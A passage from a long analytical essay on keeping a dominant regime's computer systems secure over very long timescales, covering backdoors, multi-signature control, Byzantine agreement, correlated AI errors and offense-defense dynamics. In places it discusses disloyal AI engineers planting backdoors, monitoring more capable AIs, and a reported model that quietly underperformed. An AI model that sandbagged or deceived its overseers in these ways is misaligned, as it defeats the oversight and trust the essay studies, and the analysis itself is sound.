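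The versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run any command over SSH, the standard program for logging in to a distant machine. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's speed when he noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second too long. He investigated and published his findings on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of Linux that most companies run.

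Double-compiling would not have caught this backdoor, because the release packages contained the hidden code and an honest compiler would have compiled it too. The backdoor survived for only five weeks, perhaps because anyone was free to inspect xz. But Freund wasn't looking for a backdoor, and one that ran faster might have lasted for years. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust before adding the backdoor, and an AI engineer in a million-year regime could do excellent work for a thousand years before doing the same.

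A regime would not have to rely on one overworked volunteer, as the xz project did. It could require several reviewers for every change and a proof about the finished machine code of every important program. A proof that the xz compression library only ever reads and writes the data it receives would have made the backdoor impossible.

### Several signatures on every order

Shared authorisation requires several keyholders to agree before anything happens. Each soldier could store the published keys of eleven officers and obey only orders that at least six of them had signed. One bribed officer could then do nothing, and neither could five. (Splitting a single key into shares, as in section 5, gives similar protection, but separate signatures also show who agreed.)

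The internet already depends on such an arrangement. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, guards the key at the root of the system that authenticates domain names. At each of its two sites, at least three of seven appointed keyholders have to attend before staff can use the key. The extra locks make the key somewhat less available. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a signing ceremony because a safe wouldn't open.

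This protection depends on the officers turning traitor independently of one another. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of being a traitor, the chance that at least six betray the regime is about 4 in 10 billion, the same as for the eleven sites in section 5. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that something, such as a shared grievance, turns them all at once. That is more than 200,000 times as likely as six separate betrayals, so adding more officers would hardly help.

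Someone could also fool all the officers at once. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The hackers had altered the web page the signers used, so it displayed a routine transfer while the signers were giving away control of the funds. Having separate keys didn't prevent the theft because the signers all relied on the same page.

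### Four machines and one traitor

Machines that share authority also have to agree with one another, and a traitor can try to stop them by telling different machines different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) imagines generals camped around an enemy city who must all attack or all retreat, although some are traitors. If the generals can send only unsigned messages, the loyal ones can be sure of agreeing only when more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal, so tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

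Section 5 left open how the sites that hold shares of a key agree on which shares are current. Suppose site A tells sites B and C whether to use the old shares or the new ones, and one of the three sites may be malicious. B might receive "new" from A, while C reports that A sent "old". B can't tell whether C's report is false or A sent two different messages.

A fourth site solves the problem. A sends its choice to B, C and D, which then send one another what they received. Each of them now has three reports and follows the majority.

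| Traitor | Reports that B has | Reports that C has | Reports that D has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, who claims that A said "old" | new (A), new (C), old (D) | new (A), new (B), old (D) | Irrelevant | B and C use the new shares |
| A, who tells B and C "new" and D "old" | new (A), new (C), old (D) | new (A), new (B), old (D) | old (A), new (B), new (C) | B, C and D use the new shares |

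Three generals can't cope with one traitor, and the limit for larger groups follows from this. If some method let nine generals cope with three traitors, three generals could use it by each playing three of the nine. One traitor among them would then play at most three traitors, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor. That is impossible, so nine generals can't cope with three traitors. Eleven sites can cope with three, but the paper's method needs about 5,000 messages for each decision.

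Signatures remove the limit. If A signs "new" for B and "old" for D, B and D can compare the messages and see that A is a traitor, because only A could have signed both. The loyal sites can then agree however many traitors there are. The unconditional tags from section 5 can't do this, because D can make any tag it can check, and so could forge a message from A. A regime that refused to rely on any unproved assumption would have to keep more than two-thirds of its sites loyal, while one that accepted hash-based signatures would not.

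The sites can agree on a bad value. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a radar gives a meaningless reading, their method only ensures that every processor uses the same reading. The theorem also takes the number of traitors as given, so it doesn't protect against the common-mode failures described in section 1.

### Resets and votes among copies

In the Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry that a loyal AI might gradually change its goals as it learns, so they suggest resetting it often to a state the institution has tested thoroughly. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the situation and let them discuss it. An AI that needs long experience, such as one doing research, would have to get each new idea approved by supervisors who had spent less time on the subject.

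They also suggest taking a majority vote to remove drift that is "effectively random". Resets and votes work extremely well against that kind of drift. Suppose each of eleven copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of changing its goals, independently of the others, and the institution resets them all every night. The chance that six of them change on the same day at least once in a million years is about 1 in 14 billion trillion.

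A reset restores any flaw the original had, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make. If eleven identical copies read the same summary, they tend to make the same mistake. Giving them different summaries helps only if the mistake depends on how the question is worded.

Engineers once hoped that if different people wrote the same program separately, their versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this hope. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar readings justified launching an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

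Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together. The programs that failed together often came from different universities, so copying is an unlikely explanation. The students had made the same natural mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case.

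Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single problem and did not show that voting was useless. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Forty-eight programs, written in three languages with models from several companies, passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs then failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common shared mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is far too big when the points are almost in a line.

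Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and outvoting it accounts for much of the improvement. The worst groups failed on 419 tests because two or more of their members shared a mistake.

AI systems also share mistakes when they make judgements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, the judges are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent ones. With the measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones,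 and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. Perfect copies always make the same errors, so c is 1 and a million copies are equivalent to one judge.

A regime would probably want very capable guards from a single trusted source, but such guards are more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they were individually accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These studies measured mistakes on test questions, not disloyalty, but they give no reason to expect disloyalty to be less correlated.

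One remedy is to take a lone dissenter seriously instead of outvoting it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on each of 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that if just a few testers suspected a problem, they could raise the alarm and have everyone reset. This would make it harder for a flaw to spread unnoticed, but a single traitor could keep interrupting the government with false alarms.

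The regime could also make its guards different on purpose, by building them from several unrelated AI designs. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers deliberately create diversity by studying how parts might fail together and changing the designs to prevent it. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that AIs that each hold their own version of the institution's values might come into conflict. They lean towards one central interpretation of the values, with the other AIs checking that they follow it, but admit that this creates a single point of failure. They suggest having several central interpreters that settle their disagreements first, which again helps only if the interpreters don't share the same flaw.

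The eleven rival copies of Stalin from section 1 are a different case, because if one attempted a coup, the other ten would have a reason to stop it.

It would be difficult to measure how much independence the regime really had. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare. At section 1's yearly risk of 7 in 10 million, the average wait for a fatal failure would be 1.4 million years. The regime could simulate a million copies of itself for several years each, but the simulations would include only situations that somebody had thought of.

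Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reasonably reply that a dominant institution could test its AIs far more thoroughly than anyone tests people. It could put copies through thousands of simulated crises, examine their internal computations, and ban any AI cleverer than the testers. But good behaviour in tests isn't conclusive. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models sometimes did worse work than it could without saying so.

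### Who may change the root of trust?

Human keyholders retire or die, and somebody has to choose their successors. Suppose eleven officers each serve for 20 years, and each new officer has the same loyalties as a randomly chosen colleague, because nobody can tell a dissenter from a loyalist. If one dissenter joins, the number of dissenters is as likely to rise as to fall at each change, and they have a 1 in 6 chance of reaching a majority of six before none are left. A million years would require 550,000 appointments. For an even chance that dissenters never gain a majority in that time, at most about 1 appointment in 130,000 could introduce a new dissenter.

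No human institution has been that good at choosing people, which is a strong argument for giving the posts to AIs that don't age. But the regime must still decide whether anyone may change the root of trust, which here is the list of published keys in every soldier and the program that checks them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. If six of the eleven officers may change the list, those six can stage a coup by replacing it with keys of their own. The soldiers' computers would process the change as routine maintenance, and the soldiers would obey only those six from then on.

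If nobody may change the list, nobody can repair it after an enemy learns to forge the signatures. The enemy could keep forging them for the rest of the million years, and the high command would have no way to tell its soldiers to stop trusting them.

ICANN faced a mild version of this dilemma when it first replaced its root key, in October 2018. Computers that updated automatically accepted the new key because the old one had signed it, but only after seeing it for 30 days. A thief with the old key would therefore have had to keep up a forgery for a month without anyone noticing. ICANN had planned the change for 2017 but postponed it for a year because too many computers did not yet have the new key. A regime could use a longer delay, say ten years, and let any of several guardians cancel a change during that time. This would make a sudden coup much harder, but it would also give an enemy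 who had broken the old scheme ten years to exploit the break.

Simple arithmetic gives one reason never to change the root. A regime that changed it once a century would make 10,000 changes in a million years. If each change had a 1 in 10,000 chance of putting the wrong people in control, the regime would have a 37 percent chance of avoiding this every time. With a permanent root that had a 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the regime would have a 90 percent chance of lasting. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish certain basic principles, but the ban works only while people obey it, whereas soldiers with a permanent root would have no way to accept an amendment.

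This is a good argument for parts that are simple enough to get right the first time. The tags in section 5 need no unproved assumption, and engineers could prove that a small program checks them correctly. The regime could also allow safe repairs to such a program by having the old version accept a replacement only with a machine-checked proof that the replacement meets the same specification.

But the argument doesn't extend to an AI's goals, because nobody can write the specification that a replacement would have to meet. Suppose the regime's judges are all copies of one AI, and after 300 years they turn out to misread a clause of the constitution. Their mistake will be law for the next 999,700 years unless someone has the power to correct them, and whoever has that power could also use it to change judges who read the clause properly.

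A root of trust also has to be stored in a physical object, such as a chip, and chips wear out. A factory that makes replacement chips can put a different list of keys in them, regardless of the constitution's rules on amendments. The old soldiers could inspect each new chip before accepting it, but then whoever supplied their inspection equipment could decide which chips passed.

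## Do attackers or defenders gain more as both improve?

A regime could prove its smallest and most important programs correct (section 6), but most software is too large or too hard to specify for that. The security of unproved software depends on whether defenders or attackers find each flaw first, and AI is making both sides much better at finding flaws.

### Why flaws might run out

A program has a finite number of lines, so it has a finite number of flaws. Its developers can search for them before anyone else sees the code. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, from Schneier on Security, points out that once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it again. An attacker who finds a flaw has an advantage only until someone else finds it too. Defenders who keep searching should therefore eventually remove every flaw, and better tools should help them do so sooner.

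*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) turns this argument into a formula. Suppose a system has 10 flaws and each side finds some of them at random. The attackers can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed, so if the attackers find A flaws and the defenders find D, the attackers can expect to have A × (10 − D)/10 usable ones. This number rises from 0.9 when each side finds one flaw to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten.

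Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. An enemy can go around half a wall, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line through Belgium in 1940, so the second half adds much more protection than the first.

The formula assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both sides used similar AI models, they would tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would help the defenders. An attacker with the same blind spots as the regime can't see the flaws that the regime missed, so shared blind spots are an advantage here, although they badly weakened majority votes in section 7.

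The formula also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would win decisively if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. This is hard for anyone who keeps writing software.

### An attacker needs only one

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites an argument by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson that a large number of obscure flaws favours the attacker, who has to find only one. Suppose a system has a million flaws and each takes an average of a billion hours to find. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. Defenders who search for 10 million hours can expect to find about 10,000 of the million, so despite doing 10,000 times as much work, they have only a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's flaw.

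This was discouraging when all the searchers were human. But the ten million AI engineers described in section 6, working day and night, would spend a total of 240 million hours a day searching. After 11 weeks, there would be a 99 percent chance that none of the million flaws was left.

That calculation assumes all flaws are equally hard to find, and some are surely much harder than others. Suppose another thousand flaws each take a million times as long to find. The engineers would need about 130,000 years to be 99 percent sure they had found them all. But these flaws would be just as hard for the rebel to find. At 1,000 hours a year, he would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding even one in a million years. A regime that searches far harder than its enemies can miss some flaws and still be fairly safe.

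The weakness in this reasoning is that finding a flaw doesn't always depend on the hours spent looking. The attack that broke SIKE, for example, used an old theorem (section 2), not a longer search. Someone with the right idea can find in an afternoon a flaw that ten million engineers without it would never find.

A simpler model leaves out the hours and depends only on who finds each flaw first. Suppose a system has 100 fatal flaws, each of which would let an attacker overthrow the regime. If the defenders have a 99 percent chance of finding any given flaw first, independently of the others, their chance of finding all 100 first is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. At 99.99 percent per flaw, it is 99 percent.

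The last column of this table shows what happens if 100 new fatal flaws also appear every year.

| Chance of finding a given flaw first | Chance of finding all 100 first | Time with an even chance of survival, if 100 new flaws appear each year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 8 months |
| 99.99% | 99% | 69 years |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 6,900 years |
| 99.999999% | 99.9999% | 690,000 years |

If defenders are good enough to make a fixed system 99 percent safe, attackers would probably still break a changing one within a human lifetime. Writing safer code helps but isn't enough by itself. Even if only one new fatal flaw appeared each year, the defenders' chance of missing it would have to be no more than 7 in 10 million, the limit from section 1.

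### Freezing the software

A regime could stop introducing new flaws if it stopped changing its software. In the second row of the table, it would search the system once, fix the 100 flaws and then leave the code alone, and its 99 percent chance of survival would not shrink over time. This is the case from section 1, where a design either contains a fatal flaw or does not.

Security fixes can fail or create new flaws. In one large sample of open-source projects, about 7 percent of security fixes failed to close the hole completely. The process of fixing flaws still ends as long as each fix creates less than one new flaw on average. If one fix in 20 creates a new flaw, for example, the regime has to make about 105 fixes instead of 100.

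But if code is frozen, attackers can study it for a million years. The 99.99 percent in the table has to cover that whole period, including every idea anyone has during it. In software that changes every month, an undiscovered flaw may vanish before anyone exploits it. Schneier's essay describes an extreme version, "instant software", which an AI writes for one user and deletes afterwards. Attackers usually can't get a copy to study, and finding a flaw in one program does little to help them attack the next.

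Constantly changing code might be the better defence over a few decades, but over a million years it looks better to freeze the few programs that guard everything else. If changes keep introducing fatal flaws, an imperfect defender will eventually fail to fix one before an attacker uses it. The stagnant regime that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could easily freeze its code, but would have to change it if someone later discovered a flaw.

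### Have flaws ever run out?

Researchers began measuring this about 20 years ago. Rescorla used a public database to count the security flaws reported each quarter in four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If undiscovered flaws were running out, reports about each version should have become rarer as it aged. He found no clear decline in any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a convincing fall in reports.

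Rescorla concluded that people might be finding flaws at a constant rate. That would mean the stock of flaws was so large that removing a few hundred made no visible difference. An attacker would also be unlikely to find any particular flaw that a defender had found, so announcing that flaw might do more harm than good.

His database often didn't say when a flaw had entered the code. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), avoided this problem by using the complete change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and found that 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

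This is evidence that a stock of flaws can run down, but it ran down slowly. Half of the original flaws that people found had survived for at least 2.6 years after the first version in the study. By one statistical estimate, people had found only about 68 percent of the original flaws by the end, despite the developers' efforts. An earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), had been more hopeful, but Ozment later added a note saying that the larger data set showed the decline starting later and going more slowly than he had estimated.

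Nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws, either, so fewer reports might mean that there were fewer flaws or that the people looking had moved on to something more popular.

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both programs became more secure with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did. This gives some support to both halves of the argument, that the stock of old flaws shrinks and that programmers keep adding new ones. Firefox had nearly ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD, even though its flaws lasted less time on average, so finding flaws quickly is not enough to make a program safe.

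### What AI found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unreported flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of them were still unpatched at the time, so Anthropic described only a few. One of these, which OpenBSD's developers had already fixed, would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine over a network. The flaw had been in the code for 27 years, so it went unnoticed through most of Ozment and Schechter's study and the 15 years that Shi and colleagues added.

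A pessimist can say that a serious flaw survived 27 years of work by some of the most careful programmers in the world. An optimist can reply that it has now been fixed, and that defenders would need a machine that finds thousands of flaws in a few weeks to reach the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where further investment by both sides favors defense. Both are right about this flaw, but they disagree about how many similar ones remain.

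A more practical problem is that a fix protects only the machines where someone has installed it, and publishing it now shows attackers where to look long before most users have done so. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, writes that organisations take 243 days on average to patch a flaw. Attackers now start exploiting a flaw about three hours after its disclosure, down from about 10 months five years ago. Starting from known flaws, Mythos Preview produced eight different working attacks within a few hours for well under $20,000.

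A regime that owned all the machines could install a fix everywhere within minutes, but a rushed fix can itself put a system out of use. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, among others. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. There was no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Schneier proposes having AI test each patch on a copy of the system first, which a rich regime could do for every machine it had.

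### A network that fell every time

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack takes 32 steps, and the model completed an average of 22.

Eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, took it over without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), that model made 12 runs, and the quickest took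 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models a head start. More importantly, nobody was defending the network. An attacker may need only one flaw to get in, but taking over a network takes many steps, and a defender who notices any one of them can throw the intruder out. If each of 32 steps had a 10 percent chance of being noticed, an attacker would finish unnoticed only about 3 percent of the time. AI attackers might be much stealthier than that, but a test without defenders can't measure this.

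The low price also helps defenders. A company could pay $168 to have the same model attack its own network, close the route it found, and repeat this until the model failed. A thousand attacks would cost $168,000. This would put Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument into practice, and whether it worked would depend on how many routes there were and how many new ones each change to the network created.

Some evidence also suggests that the hardest targets still resist attack. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, has them look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent and 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

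### The transition and the end state

Most people who write about this expect attackers to gain first, as the model predicts. They differ in how much they trust the model's prediction of what happens afterwards.

Schneier seems to have become more hopeful within six months. In October 2025, he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents might give attackers, who already had the advantage, a complete one. They also sketched how networks might eventually find and repair their own flaws. In the essay on instant software, from April 2026, Schneier deliberately took an optimistic view and argued that AI would favour the defender in newly written software. He was less sure about old software, such as the programs in factory equipment and cheap internet-connected devices, which often has nobody to maintain it and sometimes can't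 be patched. He also doubted that AI would become as good at fixing flaws as at finding them.

Even in Schneier's best case, attackers turn to tricking users, stealing passwords and exploiting rules that work as written but not as intended. They also try to corrupt the defending AIs, and he thinks there might always be a "trusting trust" problem like the one in Thompson's lecture. If he is right, the insiders discussed in section 7 would matter more once attackers ran out of software flaws.

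Healey, who has twice worked on cybersecurity at the White House, published his article in Lawfare, a law and national security website. He compares the coming years to a forest fire that clears out old, neglected software. A new ecosystem might then grow in which people have found and patched every flaw, but only after "a march through years of hell". He calls that outcome speculative. Patching depends on managers and institutions that have often failed to act, and ordinary defences don't cover much of the world's industrial and medical equipment, satellites and weapons. He also expects the best protection to come from a few very large AI companies. A dominant institution could accept that centralisation, but a flaw in the one defending AI would expose every system it protects at once.

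In *The End-State Fallacy*, Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, argues that AI is currently strengthening attackers faster than defenders. He accepts that AI might one day check every line of code and patch flaws faster than attackers can use them, but he thinks it is a mistake to reason from that end state to the present, because doing so distracts people from what attackers are gaining now. A year earlier, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) similarly predicted in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that attackers would gain more in the short term, but that the balance could eventually shift towards defenders if they made a coordinated effort.

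A bad decade for defenders is weak evidence about whether a regime could be secure for a million years, because the regime might not begin until that decade was over. It could then write new software with the best tools available and stop using the old. The remaining danger from the transition would be anything attackers had left behind in tools or designs the regime still used, such as a backdoor in a compiler or a chip design.

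These writers also have a lower standard for security than a regime would. Almost everyone who works in security today would be satisfied if hackers rarely succeeded. In that world, described in the second row of the table, a regime that kept changing its software would have a 50% chance of lasting 69 years.

### What a few years can show about a limit

The claim that defence eventually wins is about how a process ends, but all the data come from near its beginning. In the OpenBSD study, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people reported about 19 of the original flaws a year at the start and about 9 a year at the end, seven and a half years later. Two simple curves pass through both points, so such data can settle little about how the process ends.

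On the first curve, the rate keeps halving about every seven years. People would find about 87 more of the original flaws, nearly all within 50 years, and then almost certainly no more. On the second, the rate falls more and more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. People would still be finding a flaw every 20 months after 200 years, and would find about 1,400 in a million years. A regime that froze its software would be safe on the first curve but would need repairs indefinitely on the second. Ozment and Schechter report that exponential curves, like the first, did not fit their data. That counts against the optimist, though 87 flaws is a small sample and the searchers were human.

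AI makes the older data less relevant, and may soon make the newer data less relevant too. In April 2025, Guo and colleagues left flaws in cryptographic protocols out of their study because AI could not yet find them. Fifteen months later, Claude halved the effective key length of HAWK. Predicting that AI attackers will never pass Irregular's Elite challenges would be at least as risky as assuming in April 2025 that AI would remain unable to find cryptographic flaws.

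Ecologists count fish with a method that can also estimate how many flaws are left in a program, and it works better than watching the rate of reports. Suppose one AI finds 80 flaws and another, working separately, finds 60, including 48 that the first one found. The second AI found 60 percent of the first one's flaws, so it has probably found about 60 percent of all the flaws, which makes about 100 in total. Together the AIs have found 92, so about eight remain. But if the two AIs have the same blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. A regime that relied on copies of one trusted AI might therefore wrongly conclude that it had found every flaw.

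A more convincing test would keep a program unchanged and have each new generation of AI search it for flaws. If the first generation found 1,000 flaws and the next three found 100, 10 and 1 new ones, even though each searched better than the last, the optimist would have strong evidence that almost no flaws were left. A regime could keep such a record for centuries and limit who else was allowed to search in the meantime.

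Even that record would cover only the kinds of flaw that the searchers knew how to recognise. Before 2018, searchers using ever better methods could have found fewer and fewer programming mistakes in a program, and eventually none, even though it ran on an ordinary processor and was vulnerable to Spectre all along.

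## Does a regime need unbreakable systems at all?

No search can rule out unknown kinds of flaw in a program, so a regime might do better to plan for some of its defences to fail. The loosest standard in section 1 allows any number of breaches as long as none overthrows the regime. The regime could watch everyone who might attack, replace each cryptographic scheme before an enemy breaks it, or stop people from learning how to attack.

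### Watching every possible attacker

In Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's Forethought report, a dominant institution would keep power mostly through force and surveillance. It would control far more loyal AIs than there were people or disloyal AIs, so it could assign one AI to watch each person constantly. A serious plot would probably take many steps, any of which might give it away, and the institution could learn from each mistake it noticed.

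In 2022, by the report's figures, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. Using that much to watch each of the world's eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times what the world economy produces. But the report cites estimates that the price of computing falls between 6-fold and 300-fold each decade. At the slowest rate, the annual cost would drop to about $20 trillion in two decades, and a world full of AI workers would be much richer.

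A regime's computers don't have to be as secure if it also has surveillance. Suppose people start 1,000 plots a year. To keep the yearly risk of overthrow to 7 in 10 million, a regime without surveillance could allow each plot only a 7 in 10 billion chance of success. If watchers stop 99.99 percent of plots, one gets past them every ten years on average, and it can have a 7 in a million chance of success for the same yearly risk.

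Surveillance works best against attacks that need equipment. The attack on SIKE needed only an old theorem and one processor core, and a watcher would have had to understand the mathematics to recognize it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see a similar problem with AIs, since a loyal AI might not understand what a more capable, disloyal one was doing. This is another reason for the ban on more capable AIs mentioned in section 7.

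### Surveillance runs on computers too

An intruder who controls a surveillance system's software can make it report that nothing is happening. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, replayed recordings of normal readings to the plant's operators. Intruders can also use a surveillance system for their own spying. In 2004 and 2005, somebody secretly switched on the police wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

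This makes the argument from surveillance partly circular, because the watchers who protect the regime's computers also rely on those computers for their own protection. A regime could limit the problem with a second group of watchers that had its own cameras and shared no software with the first. One-way links could carry data to this group without letting anything back out, and small programs proved correct (section 6) could read the data as it arrived. Surveillance could then reduce what has to be perfect to a few small programs and the chips they run on, but it couldn't eliminate the need for perfect software. The second group would also be insiders, who would know better than anyone how to avoid being seen.

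### Rebuilding from copies

The Forethought report adds that an institution could store copies of everything important across the Earth, so that only a worldwide disaster could stop it from rebuilding. Software can cause a disaster on that scale. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers around the world at the shipping company Maersk, including nearly all of about 150 servers that held copies of the same essential directory. Each server was a backup for the others, and nobody had planned for losing them all at once. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk used that copy to help rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days.

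A regime could keep some copies disconnected on purpose, but an exact copy also contains the flaw that let the attacker in. If the regime wipes its machines and reloads them, the attacker can break in again the same way. Somebody has to find and fix the flaw first, and the whole army may have to be switched off in the meantime. An attacker who already commands the army can also send it to destroy the copies.

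One response to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's worry about hacks under centralised power (section 1) is to divide that power. If 100 provinces each had an equal share of the army and separately designed software, an intruder who took over one province would control 1 percent of the army, and the other 99 could retake the province. But provinces independent enough to survive each other's hacks are also independent enough to fight each other, and the regime was supposed to be safe from war because it had no rivals. The regime could try to prevent such wars by giving every province the same loyal AI alongside its different software, but that would bring back the shared mistakes described in section 7.

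### Renewing old signatures

Archivists have a way to keep trusting old documents after the cryptography that protected them becomes weak. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, proposed a method for timestamping digital documents, and they soon showed, with Dave Bayer, how to renew the timestamps. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, sets out the details. Suppose the regime adopts a constitution in 2100:

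1. The archive hashes the constitution and sends the hash to a timestamping office, which adds the date and signs both.
2. By 2140 the signature scheme looks weak, though nobody can forge it yet. The office signs the old timestamp again, with a new scheme and the new date.
3. By 2170 the hash function looks weak. Another signature on the old hash wouldn't help, because somebody might soon be able to write a different constitution with the same hash. The archive therefore hashes the constitution itself again, together with both timestamps, using a new hash function, and the office signs the result.

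A reader in the year 3000 checks the newest timestamp with the scheme then in use. That timestamp shows that the older ones already existed when nobody could forge them.

The method can fail if somebody breaks a scheme secretly. A forger who could imitate the office's signature in 2139 could write a false constitution, give it a timestamp from 2100, and have the office renew it honestly in 2140. Haber and Stornetta designed a partial remedy, intended to catch dishonest timestamping offices. Each timestamp includes a hash of the previous one, so anyone inserting a false timestamp has to redo all the later ones. From 1995 their company, Surety, also published a hash of its records every week in the *New York Times*. A forger would have had to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. That would be easier for a faction inside a government that owned all the libraries.

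Renewal doesn't work for secrets, because a regime can re-encrypt its own copy of a message with a stronger scheme but not the copy an eavesdropper recorded. In an advisory of December 2026, which Tsai reproduces, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, has a rule of thumb that a scheme must last for as long as the data must stay secret plus the time it takes to replace the scheme. If replacement takes ten years, a scheme that protects secrets for a thousand years has to last 1,010 years. The regime could move a hidden backup if its location leaked, but it couldn't change the internal details of its original AI without losing what it meant to preserve. It would have to protect those details with one-time pads or never transmit them.

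### Combining several schemes

Browsers that pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve (section 3) are using hybrid encryption. They use each method to agree on a secret, then hash the two secrets together to make the key, so an attacker who can break only one method lacks part of the input. Martin reports that CIRG, the cryptographers' review group, recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations so that a single break can't defeat them all.

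A regime could sign each order with three or four schemes instead of the two in section 2. Suppose each scheme has a 2 percent chance of breaking each year, independently of the others, so that it lasts 50 years on average. The regime replaces each scheme some time after it breaks. A forger can succeed only while all the schemes in use are broken.

| Schemes used together | Average time until a forger succeeds, if each replacement takes 1 year | The same, if each takes 25 years |
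|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 50 years |
| 2 | 1,300 years | about 100 years |
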